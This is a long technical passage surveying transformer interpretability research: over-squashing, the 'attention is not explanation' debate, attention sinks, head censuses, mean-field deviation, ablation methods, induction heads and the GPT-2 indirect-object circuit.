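Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that two different texts can produce almost the same vector at the last position, which determines the next token. If the second text is a copy of the first with the last token repeated once more, these vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows, provided that the influence of position information fades to zero with distance.

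The softmax causes this because attention scores are bounded, so in a long enough text no single token can keep a fixed share of the weight. If 1,000 positions have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.001, and one more copy of a token hardly changes the average. Computers then round the difference away. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, 1.001 rounds to 1.

Unlike the rank-collapse theorem, this one covers networks with residual connections, MLP layers and normalisation, but it places restrictions on the text. The last token has to be repeated, because otherwise the residual connection would keep the two final vectors apart. Barbero and colleagues also show that position information can prevent the effect. The attention weights for an alternating sequence that starts 1, 0, 1, 0 need not approach those for one that starts 0, 1, 0, 1, however long the sequences get.

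Gemma 7B, an open Google model, produced nearly identical final vectors for long strings of ones that differed by a single digit. At about 50 digits, the gap between the vectors was close to the smallest difference the number format could represent. Varied digits delayed the effect, and in a copying task a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. Ordinary documents resemble the varied digits far more than the string of ones, so the theorem doesn't imply that a model will confuse two contracts that differ in one clause.

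Barbero and colleagues use the term over-squashing for the more general problem that the contents of a long text have to fit into one final vector. They derive an upper limit on how sensitive that vector can be to each input token. Like rollout, the limit adds up products of attention weights over all routes through the layers, with an extra term for the residual connection. Early tokens have far more routes to the last position than late tokens do. In a 12-layer model reading the ten-token Colosseum sentence, 167,960 sequences of positions lead there from the first token, and only one from the last token.

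Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, was asked to copy the last digit of a string of ones ending in 0. It began to answer "one" when the string reached about 300 digits, but did much better when the 0 came first. A hint that the answer might not be 1 also helped a great deal, so the model could still retrieve the 0 from the long string. The derivation treats attention weights as fixed, although they change with the text, and the response can be weak even when its upper limit is high. The derivation can't establish that a given answer relied on the first paragraph.

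In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) connect this problem with rank collapse, in which all positions become alike as depth increases. The collapse at the last position occurs as the input gets longer. Rank collapse implies this collapse, but the reverse is not true. Trained models also seem to limit their own mixing, and the paper argues that attention sinks, positions that receive much of the attention weight but contribute little, slow this mixing.

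### Which words take in context

These results treat all words alike, but trained models don't mix them evenly. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (September 2026) propose that context flows mainly from informative words to uninformative ones. They tested ten models with 800 words from 16 categories. To measure how informative a word is, they put it into 150 questions, such as one about the word's gender, and recorded how far the answers differed from the average over all the words. Famous names scored higher than common ones.

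Cho and colleagues then placed every word in the same 128 sentence templates and compared each word's vectors across the sentences. The vectors of uninformative words varied more, which suggests that they contained more information from the surrounding words. Many words don't fit every template, so the researchers repeated the test on grammatical sentences only.

How much one word alters another also depends on whether the two match. Cho and colleagues ran pairs such as "Newton, he", saved the vector at the second word and patched it into runs that contained only that word. A larger change in the answers meant that the first word had altered the second word's vector more. In layer 5 of Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, nouns for people and animals altered the vector at "who" more than the vector at "which".

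To explain this, they split each head's W_QK into pairs of directions, as Franco and Crovella did, and split W_OV the same way. A word has a large effect on another when the two words' vectors line up with a matching pair in W_QK and the source word's vector also lines up with a strong reading direction in W_OV. Informative words tended to line up better with the strongest directions on the source side. In one head of Llama 3.2-1B, a pair of directions links "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween", and setting that pair's strength to zero weakened the link.

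The evidence for the general rule is correlational, and the ablation covers only selected examples. Cho and colleagues labelled the directions automatically and caution that such labels can look convincing even for random directions. If the rule holds, though, it counts against the fixed one-half in rollout, because "he" would keep less of its original vector than "Newton".

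## What attention patterns show and whether they explain outputs

An attention map shows a head's weights, usually as a text with the heavily weighted words shaded. Making one requires no experiment on the model, and by the late 2010s researchers often presented such maps as explanations of a model's decisions. In 2019 they began to dispute whether the maps explain anything, largely because of mixing, which leaves the vector at one word's position carrying information from other words too. Most of the models involved were recurrent networks, which transformers have since largely replaced.

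### The case against attention maps

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly used recurrent networks that read in both directions, so the state at each word could hold information from any other word. A single attention layer took a weighted average of these states, and a final layer turned the average into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about a passage.

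Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a model's answer, then heavily weighted words should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to different answers.

To check the first expectation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared the ranking with two others. One used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word while the attention weights stay fixed. The other used leave-one-out, which measures context reliance directly by deleting a word and recording how much the output changes. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across tasks, attention's average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leave-one-out. On all tasks but one, leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention.

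Kendall's τ compares the rankings of all the words, and the order of the irrelevant ones is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should have lowered the other correlations just as much, but they concede that attention might still agree with the other measures about the few most important words.

When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the average τ between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They therefore suspect that the recurrent network caused the weaker agreement. Its attention weights apply to states that may contain information from the whole text, but the attention map shows each weight on a single word.

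To test the second expectation, they kept the trained model fixed and changed only the attention weights. In one negative film review, the attention map suggested that "waste" was largely responsible for the model's output of 0.01, on a scale where 1 is positive. Randomly shuffling the weights among the words changed the output by a median of 0.006. A search for weights as different as possible from the originals found a set that emphasised "was" instead and gave practically the same output. Such alternatives existed for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was summaries of patients with diabetes, where a few telling words determine the output and moving attention away from them did change it.

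In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the largest weight usually didn't change the decision. When they removed weights one after another until the decision changed, ordering them by gradients often required fewer removals than ordering them by the size of the weights.

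### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the experiment with swapped weights. A trained component computes the weights, and the rest of the network learns alongside it. Jain and Wallace broke this link by searching for new weights separately for each text, so they may have found weights that no trained model would produce. The classifier also reduces each film review in their data, 179 tokens on average, to a single number, so we should expect many different weightings to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an attention map can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

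They ran four tests of their own on recurrent classifiers. In the simplest, they gave every word the same attention weight and retrained the model. The table shows the results as F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Dataset | Recurrent model, learned weights | Recurrent model, equal weights | Single-word model, equal weights | Single-word model, learned recurrent weights | Single-word model, adversary's weights |
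|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 | | | |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | | | |

On the two news datasets, models with equal attention weights did almost as well as models with learned weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both datasets, because a task that doesn't require learned attention can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's outputs.

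Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On sentences from film reviews, the models' attention weights were similar. On summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely without anyone trying to make them differ. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for these summaries less impressive.

A stricter version of the swap trained a complete second model, the adversary, to match the first model's outputs while attending as differently as possible. On all four remaining datasets, the adversary's F1 scores matched the original's, and the average distance between the two models' attention weights was above 0.4, out of a maximum of about 0.69. So two complete models can give nearly the same outputs with very different attention. The differences in attention were smaller than those Jain and Wallace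 had found by searching separately for each text.

The last three columns of the table come from a small network that processes each word separately and uses fixed attention weights supplied from outside. This network performed better with the recurrent model's learned weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. It performed much worse with the adversary's weights on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training makes attention favour words useful for the task.

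This is good evidence that the weights carry information about the task, but weights can be useful to another model without showing which context the original model relied on. A review may contain five negative words that a model could sensibly attend to, and the model would still classify the review as negative if any one of them were removed. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish plausible explanations, which a person finds convincing, from faithful ones, which describe how the model reached its output. They advise caution about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. An operator who wants to know whether an email agent obeyed a hidden instruction needs a faithful explanation.

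### What carries over to transformers

Neither side tested a transformer. The objection about mixing applies more strongly to transformers, because they mix information across tokens at every layer. Abnar and Zuidema's experiment on verb agreement comes close to repeating the leave-one-out comparison on a transformer. It found a similar contrast, with first-layer weights tracking the effect of replacing each word much better than last-layer weights did.

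Jain and Wallace's experiment with swapped weights applies less directly to transformers. Their classifiers had one attention layer just before the output, so new weights could affect the answer in only one way. In a transformer, changing one head's weights alters a vector that every later layer may use, which can also change the weights of later heads. Brunner and colleagues proved that different weights can still give the same output from a single head in a long text. But Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also still applies, because an experimenter can insert weights that the head's own queries and keys would never produce.

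The classifiers of 2019 had one attention map per text, but a transformer has one for each of its hundreds or thousands of heads, with no built-in rule for combining them. Some later methods use ablation results to learn how much each head should count.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put the most attention weight on the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao and colleagues (2023) named such positions attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted to run models on endless text while storing keys and values only for the most recent tokens. The models broke down once the first tokens dropped out of storage, but keeping the first four along with the recent ones restored performance. Replacing those four with line breaks worked nearly as well, so performance depended on having tokens at the start of the text, but not on their content.

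When an attention head has nothing to retrieve, it can put its attention weight on a sink token, whose value vector is so short that attending to it adds almost nothing to the head's output.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) found that sinks received 60% of the attention weight across all heads in Mistral-7B, an open model with 1,024 heads. The share was highest in layer 2, at 84%. The paper defines sinks broadly, as the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions, line breaks, and any other position that takes more than 5% of the weight in a passage, so some of the 60% may be attention that retrieves information. Heads also vary widely. The median head puts at least 90% of its weight on sinks only 3.8% of the time, but a quarter of the heads do so more than 22.6% of the time.

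Oskin then took the weight a head placed on sinks and spread it evenly over the last 64 tokens. In the two layers he tested, this hurt predictions more than removing the head's output. Weight on a sink therefore in effect turns the head off, and moving that weight to ordinary words makes the head add noise.

The switch can fail when the sink is too far away. In a million-token text, Mistral-7B's loss rose by more than half a nat per token when the model kept the sink at its true distance and otherwise read only recent tokens. A rise of half a nat means the probability of the correct next token is about 39% lower on (geometric) average. When Oskin changed the sink's position number to one within the range used in training, the loss stayed flat up to a million tokens.

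*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) explains the many idle heads as a way to limit the mixing that makes the vectors at different positions alike. In Gemma 7B, changing one word altered the vectors at other positions more when the start-of-text token was missing. This explanation is compatible with the off-switch account, because that account describes what a single head does at a single position, while over-mixing is a problem for the whole network.

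If sinks exist because the weights must sum to 1, giving heads another way to write nothing should remove them. The Qwen team at Alibaba tried this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), training models with a gate that multiplies each head's result by numbers between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector at the current position. The sinks largely disappeared. These models' attention maps look cleaner but can still mislead, because a token with a weight of 0.9 contributes very little when the gate's values are close to 0.

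### Weight times length

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposes ranking positions by the length of the weighted transformed value instead of by the weight alone. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 gives a contribution of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 gives 0.5, more than five times as much. An ordinary attention map would highlight only the first position because it shows just the weights.

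In BERT, the tokens that separate sentences receive large attention weights but have short transformed vectors, so they contribute little. Brunner and colleagues reached the same conclusion using a different calculation, called effective attention.

The correction takes little compute and is worth making when reading an attention map, but it measures the length of each contribution and ignores its direction. If two positions contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contribution has length 3, but they sum to zero. A long contribution may also point in a direction that no later layer uses. The correction does not undo the mixing from earlier layers either.

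### A census of Mistral-7B

To see what heads attend to besides sinks, Oskin recorded the attention of every head in Mistral-7B at 102,400 positions in 100 2,048-token passages from four novels. He then sorted the weight that didn't go to sinks by the kind of position that received it.

| Position read | Share of non-sink weight |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
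| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words, such as articles, and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
| Earlier occurrences of the current token, or the tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Sentence and paragraph starts, numbers, matching quotes and brackets | 5.8% |

About half of the attention weight outside the sinks stays within 64 tokens. Distant content words receive less than a fifth of it, or about 7% of all attention weight.

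Few heads specialise in one kind of reading. For the median head, the most common kind accounts for only 23% of its non-sink weight, and Oskin classed just one of the 1,024 heads as nearly pure. Names such as "previous-token head" therefore describe at most a tendency in this model. However, Oskin devised the categories himself, and when he merged them into four broad families, 191 heads were almost purely local.

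The census also fits the idea that induction heads can match phrases as well as single words. In Mistral-7B, a position that follows a one-token match gets 1.7 times as much attention weight as other positions at the same distance, and a position that follows a two-token match gets 3.8 times as much. One head in layer 18 reached a ratio of 176.

Attention weights alone don't show whether what a head attends to is related to the output. To test for a connection, Oskin used attention patterns to make predictions. He started with a simple forecaster based on word statistics and added a rule that finds the word certain heads attend to and copies the word after it. He then measured how much the rule increased the forecaster's agreement with the model's top choice, using heads he had selected on other novels.

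For 16 heads that read distant content, the rule raised agreement by about 1.6 percentage points. Always copying from the latest occurrence of the current word, without using any head, added 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule based on the text alone added just under 1 point. Heads that read the current token, the previous token or tokens 9 to 16 positions back added at most 0.08 points. What these heads read appears to help build the vector at the current position but not to indicate the next word.

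The 16 heads do more than match repeated phrases. In one novel, the model completed "said the" with "sergeant" while these heads attended to "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. Oskin compared the heads with a rule that picks the earlier occurrence with the longest matching run of words before it. Where the heads were right and the rule was wrong, nearly 80% of the occurrences the heads picked shared no preceding word with the current text.

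These gains are small and come from one model processing novels. They are also correlations. Oskin didn't remove any of the 16 heads, so the model might have produced the same words without them.

He also asked questions about an item hidden in a long document among three similar decoys. When the question named the item, Mistral-7B found it about nine times out of ten from 32,000 tokens away. When the question only described the item, the models he tested were right about 95% of the time if it was nearby but at most 16% of the time at 32,000 tokens or more. A model asked about "the pet" may therefore miss a distant passage about "the cat", even though the passage is in its context.

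### Which heads respond to the particular text

A head that always attends from "of" to "city" will have a striking attention map for any text that contains both words. The map alone doesn't show whether the pattern is specific to this text or typical of the head. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) distinguish the two by comparing each head's behaviour with its average.

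They run the model on a large collection of web text and record two averages for each head. One is W(s, t), the average weight that a token s gives to a token t when both are present. The other is μ(t), the average transformed value at t. For a new text, they predict the head's behaviour from these averages. If each token occurs only once, the prediction is

predicted weight on t = W(s, t) / sum of W(s, t′) over all tokens t′ in the text

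predicted output = sum over t of (predicted weight on t) × μ(t)

Suppose a head at "of" gives "city" an average weight of 0.3, and gives "the" and "of" itself 0.15 each. In a text with only these three tokens, the predicted weights are these averages rescaled to sum to 1, which gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Adler and colleagues call this prediction the mean field. It depends only on which tokens are present, not on their order. They measure a head's deviation from the mean field by comparing the directions of the predicted and actual outputs. The deviation is 0 when the two point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

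A head can deviate because its attention weights are unusual or because the vectors it reads are unusual. Adler and colleagues split the deviation exactly into these two parts, and an attention map would show only the first.

Replacing the heads' outputs with the predicted ones is similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test, but more demanding. Adler and colleagues did this at 19 points in the training of three models from the open Pythia family, whose developers released copies from throughout training. They replaced outputs at the 1,000 most common tokens, which cover about 65% of positions. During roughly the first 100 steps, this made almost no difference to the models' predictions, although the models were improving fast. After about step 128 it made their predictions worse, and the effect grew sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when induction heads reportedly form. Heads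 thus follow token statistics early in training, and later begin to depend on the order and content of the particular text.

In trained models, the deviation tends to be larger when the answer has to come from the prompt. In GPT-2 small, it averaged 0.46 on random tokens that repeat an earlier sequence and 0.37 on lists of examples such as "hot:cold", compared with 0.29 on both ordinary web text and random tokens before any repetition. Replacing attention with the predictions raised the loss by more than 9 nats on the repeated sequences and the example lists, and by 2.4 nats on web text. The loss fell slightly on random tokens before any repetition.

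A high deviation doesn't necessarily mean that attending to the context helped the model predict the next token. The deviation was as high for the random tokens as for ordinary text, even though their next token was unpredictable and the context couldn't help. Adler and colleagues attribute this to the strangeness of the random sequences, which makes averages taken from normal writing a poor fit. They therefore use the measure to compare kinds of prompt and don't claim that it ranks individual prompts.

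They also ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by averaging each head's output over many texts and then comparing it with the prediction. The top 20 include three induction heads and five heads that other researchers had already linked to copying names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. Five more move information about absolute position. Another four seem to move content such as the topic of a document, but these labels rest mainly on examples with large deviations. The remaining three have no settled role.

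The five name-copying heads are unusual more for the vectors they read than for where they read, so an attention map would not show most of what distinguishes them. Three of the position heads put their attention weight on the start-of-text token and write out its position. On a map, they would look just like heads that use that token as an attention sink.

A head can rank low and still be important. Several previous-token heads rank near the bottom, including some that supply induction heads with information they need. The averages predict such a head's attention badly in any one text because all its weight falls on a single position. Over many texts, however, its output averages to a statistic of which tokens tend to follow which, and the prediction captures this. Heads that always attend to earlier copies of the same token rank low for a similar reason.

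Adler and colleagues propose that retrieval from context generally works in two stages. Early heads apply the same rule at every position, before it is clear which results will be needed, and later heads use those results selectively. The hypothesis fits the two circuits they examined, both in one small model. If it holds more widely, a search for heads that respond to the particular text will tend to find the later heads and miss the early ones they depend on.

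### When there is no full map to read

All these methods require the attention weights. For a single head and a text of 128,000 tokens, the full table of weights has about 16 billion entries, so fast implementations avoid storing it. The best known, FlashAttention, processes the text in blocks and keeps only running totals. Its output is mathematically identical to that of ordinary attention, as Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, but it does not return the weights. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, had to use an unoptimised implementation to get them. The weights for one position are easier to recover, since they require only that position's query and the keys.

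Hybrid models have attention maps for only some of their layers, because the rest move information with methods that take less compute than full attention. Gupta and Tembey report that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has full attention only in every fourth layer, ten layers in total. Its other layers carry information forward in a compressed running state, which has no separate weight for each earlier token. A word can therefore influence the output without receiving weight from any attention head, and even a complete set of attention maps omits some of the ways the context affects the output.

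## Experiments that remove heads in short prompts

Removing an attention head and running the model again tests more directly whether the model needed what the head retrieved, which even a complete attention map can't show. Most of these experiments use a single sentence or a short list of examples, so that researchers know which words the right answer has to come from. The best-known experiments date from 2022 and 2023 and used models that are small and old by current standards. Later work has changed how to interpret their results.

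### What to write in a removed head's place

During training, a model's later layers adapt to a residual stream that includes every head's output, so researchers who remove a head must choose a replacement for its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference texts. Resample ablation uses the head's output on another text, chosen at random, and repeats the run with many such texts.

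Suppose a head that copies names writes two numbers. The first is always 4 and signals that a name comes next. The second is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John", and the two names are equally common. When the answer is "Mary", the head writes (4, 1).

| Method | Written instead of (4, 1) | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | That a name comes next, and which name |
| Mean ablation | (4, 0) | Which name |
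| Resample ablation | (4, 1) or (4, −1) | Which name, with a random one in its place |

Zero ablation also erases the signal that a name comes next, so it may make the output worse for a reason unrelated to "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) got noisy results with zero ablation in GPT-2 small and suspected this problem. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output, but the mean, (4, 0), is a vector that this head never writes. Resample ablation uses only real outputs, but half of them here support the wrong name, so the model may do worse than it would with no information.

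The choice of reference texts matters too. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that repeat one of two names, like the one about Mary and John. An average over such sentences would still encode that a name occurs twice, which helps with the task, so they averaged over sentences with three different names instead.

Researchers can also limit how far the effects of a removal spread. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran each model once and stored its attention weights. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero while all heads kept their stored weights. This pattern-preserving ablation removes the content a head passes on but keeps its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head could look unimportant in this test even if an induction head depends on it, because the previous-token head affects where the induction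 head attends.

Removing any part of a network is likely to do some harm, so a good experiment also removes other heads for comparison. For example, *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) compares removing the top 2% of copying heads in each layer with removing the same number of random heads.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

In-context learning is the improvement in a model's predictions that comes from its prompt, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. They asked whether induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed, account for most of this improvement.

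The study tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. To count as an induction head, a head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise the probability that the model would predict it next. Because the sequences were random, a head couldn't succeed by using ordinary word statistics. The study covered 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, copies of each saved throughout training, and more than 50,000 ablations of single heads.

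The first line of evidence is that induction heads appeared at the same time as in-context learning improved. Both happened early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, when the training loss also showed a visible bump. In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats makes the correct token about 1.5 times as likely on (geometric) average. Models with one layer had no such change and formed no induction heads.

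A model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter book fit this account. After the change, the model was better at completing "The Dursleys" because the name had occurred before. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

However, something else might have caused both changes. Models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms that also help. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key one position earlier:

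new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. A head can then match on the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce the jump, but larger models might also use other mechanisms.

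The ablations provide the strongest evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased measured in-context learning, apparently because the model became worse at ordinary prediction, so context could improve its predictions more.

Ablation is easy to interpret in these models. With attention weights fixed, each next-token score is a sum of separate contributions (apart from a rescaling), so removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that involve it. The current token's own contribution can't depend on earlier context, so in-context learning has to come from the heads.

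This sum doesn't hold in models with MLP layers. An MLP layer might normally use two heads but work well enough with either, so removing one would show little effect. Removing a head might also disturb an MLP layer that never needed the head's information. Olsson and colleagues therefore rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong in small attention-only models and medium in small models with MLP layers.

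They ran no ablations on the large models because the computation required grows faster than model size. They estimate that a full set takes about 21 times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters. They also had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each large model, compared with 200 of each small one, so the timing was less precise. They call the evidence for large models correlational.

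Some heads in the largest model did more than copy exact sequences. One met the test for an induction head on random tokens and also attended to the matching word in an English, French or German version of the same sentence. Another was given lines such as "March snake: 0" and "gray pineapple: 3", where the number depends on the kinds of word, and put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same kinds of word. These examples make a wider role plausible, but they cover only a few tasks.

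In a comment published with the study, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how his group replaced heads' attention scores in two-layer models with the scores that the theory predicts, instead of only removing the heads. An exact previous-token rule recovered 99% of the increase in loss caused by removing the previous-token head. For the induction head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65%, and matching two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%, which left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

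Later work also separated a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) trained a small transformer to 99.99% accuracy on an artificial task, then cut only the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output. Accuracy fell to 99.98%, although that connection had helped earlier in training. After the cut, the first layer could still affect the answer through the second layer.

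### How GPT-2 small finds the remaining name

Wang and colleagues tried to explain one behaviour of GPT-2 small from beginning to end. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple method would be to find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other.

They built many such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" before the final softmax minus its score for "John". The average was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but gave it an average probability of only 49% because other words were possible too.

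To find the heads involved, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. This method takes one head's output from a run with different names and inserts it only along chosen routes, such as the direct route to the output, while the other heads keep their original values. They then looked for heads that influence the ones already found, and identified a circuit of 26 heads.

| Type of head | Number | Reads from | Reads at | Role |
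|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Detect that the name is repeated |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | Mark "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | Detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last word | second "John" | Steer the name-mover heads away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | last word | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
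| Negative name-mover | 2 | last word | "Mary" | Lower the score of the name |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | last word | mostly the names | Take over when the name-movers are missing |

Induction heads normally copy the token they attend to, which here would be "went". In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output as a sign that "John" is repeated and a pointer to where it first occurred. So a head's behavior on random sequences isn't enough to predict its role in a sentence.

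The S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name-mover heads, which would otherwise attend more to "John". The name-mover heads then put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". To check that these heads copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's output-value circuit. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

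"Interpretability in the Wild" doesn't establish why the negative name-mover heads make the right answer less likely. It speculates that lowering the model's confidence reduces its loss when its prediction is wrong.

If the model finds the answer by selecting the name that isn't repeated, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

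### How complete the circuit is

Wang and colleagues evaluated the circuit on three criteria, using mean ablation to remove heads. One criterion, faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit's performance matches the whole model's. When they removed all heads outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed within 0.46 of the original 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

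A faithful circuit may still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate circuits, either of which can produce the answer. Each would look faithful alone. Completeness therefore requires that removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model has similar effects:

incompleteness = |score of circuit without K − score of model without K|

where K is any set of heads in the circuit. If K is the whole first circuit in the example, the model still succeeds and the circuit doesn't, which exposes the missing part.

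There are too many sets to try them all. The differences were small for random sets and for sets made up of a whole type of head. But a search that added heads to K one at a time to make the difference as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit fails the hardest version of the test.

The minimality test checks whether any of the 26 heads are unnecessary. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. With those other heads removed, each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, so some of the 26 contribute very little.

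A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score. It looked more faithful than the larger circuit but did much worse on completeness, so anyone judging by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete explanation.

The study also left the MLP layers in place. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the task impossible. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, a larger model, some of the heads that strongly affected the output did not attend to the two names, so the explanation may not hold even for a closely related model.

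### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues also tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on, and found that information about position mattered more than the name itself. They replaced these heads' outputs in the original run with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had random names in the same places, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the same names but reversed their order in the first clause, the difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

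They expected this information to be the distance between the two instances of "John". Adding text at the start of the sentence made almost no difference, which suggests the information is distance rather than a fixed position number.

In 2024, researchers used sparse autoencoders to study the same heads and reached a different answer. Hundreds of features were active at the second "John" in layer 5, but only three lowered the logit difference by more than 0.2 on average when the researchers set them to zero. All three responded to repeated names, and their responses depended on whether the name's earlier instance came before or after "and".

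To test this without the autoencoders, the researchers patched in the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 from very different sentences. These used other names and had extra text at the start and between the two instances of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The patched model kept about 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of zeroing the same outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%.

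The feature analysis suggests that S-inhibition heads also increase attention to the other name when the repeated name comes before "and". One induction head supplies most of the information about "and", and its attention map looks the same whether the repeated name comes before or after that word. Removing the whole head would show that it matters, but not that it distinguishes the two orders. The analysis could not trace the whole circuit because the autoencoders for several other layers lost too much information.

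### When other heads compensate

To check that they hadn't missed any copying heads, Wang and colleagues removed all three name-mover heads at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though path patching had shown that these heads had the largest direct effects in favour of the right name. Researchers use the term self-repair when the rest of a model compensates for removed heads in this way.

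The two results come from measuring different things. Path patching along the direct route holds the other heads' outputs fixed to measure what a head itself adds to the output, while full ablation lets later components respond and so measures what the model loses overall. A head can therefore be the main source of an answer in a normal run even if the model can still produce that answer without it.

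Part of the compensation came from the backup heads. Four of the eight behave much like name-mover heads, and two others attend equally to both names and copy both. In addition, both negative heads pushed less against "Mary", and one began to support it.

Two of the eight backup heads are in layer 9, and the three name-mover heads are in layers 9 and 10. A head can't affect other heads in its own layer or earlier ones, so removing the name-mover heads can't have changed the vectors that these two backup heads wrote. At most, later components responded to those vectors differently.

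Olsson and colleagues point out that the normalisation step before the final prediction can also hide some of the effect of removing a head. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of "Mary", and the rest of the vector has length 4, at right angles to that direction. The total length is √(6² + 4²), or about 7.2, so after rescaling to length 1 the "Mary" component is 0.83. Without one head, the total length is 5 and the rescaled component is 0.60. Removing the head halves the original "Mary" component but lowers the rescaled one by only 28%, even if no other head changes its output.

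Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can work with parts missing because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They did not test this, and they say both the cause and the mechanism remain unclear.

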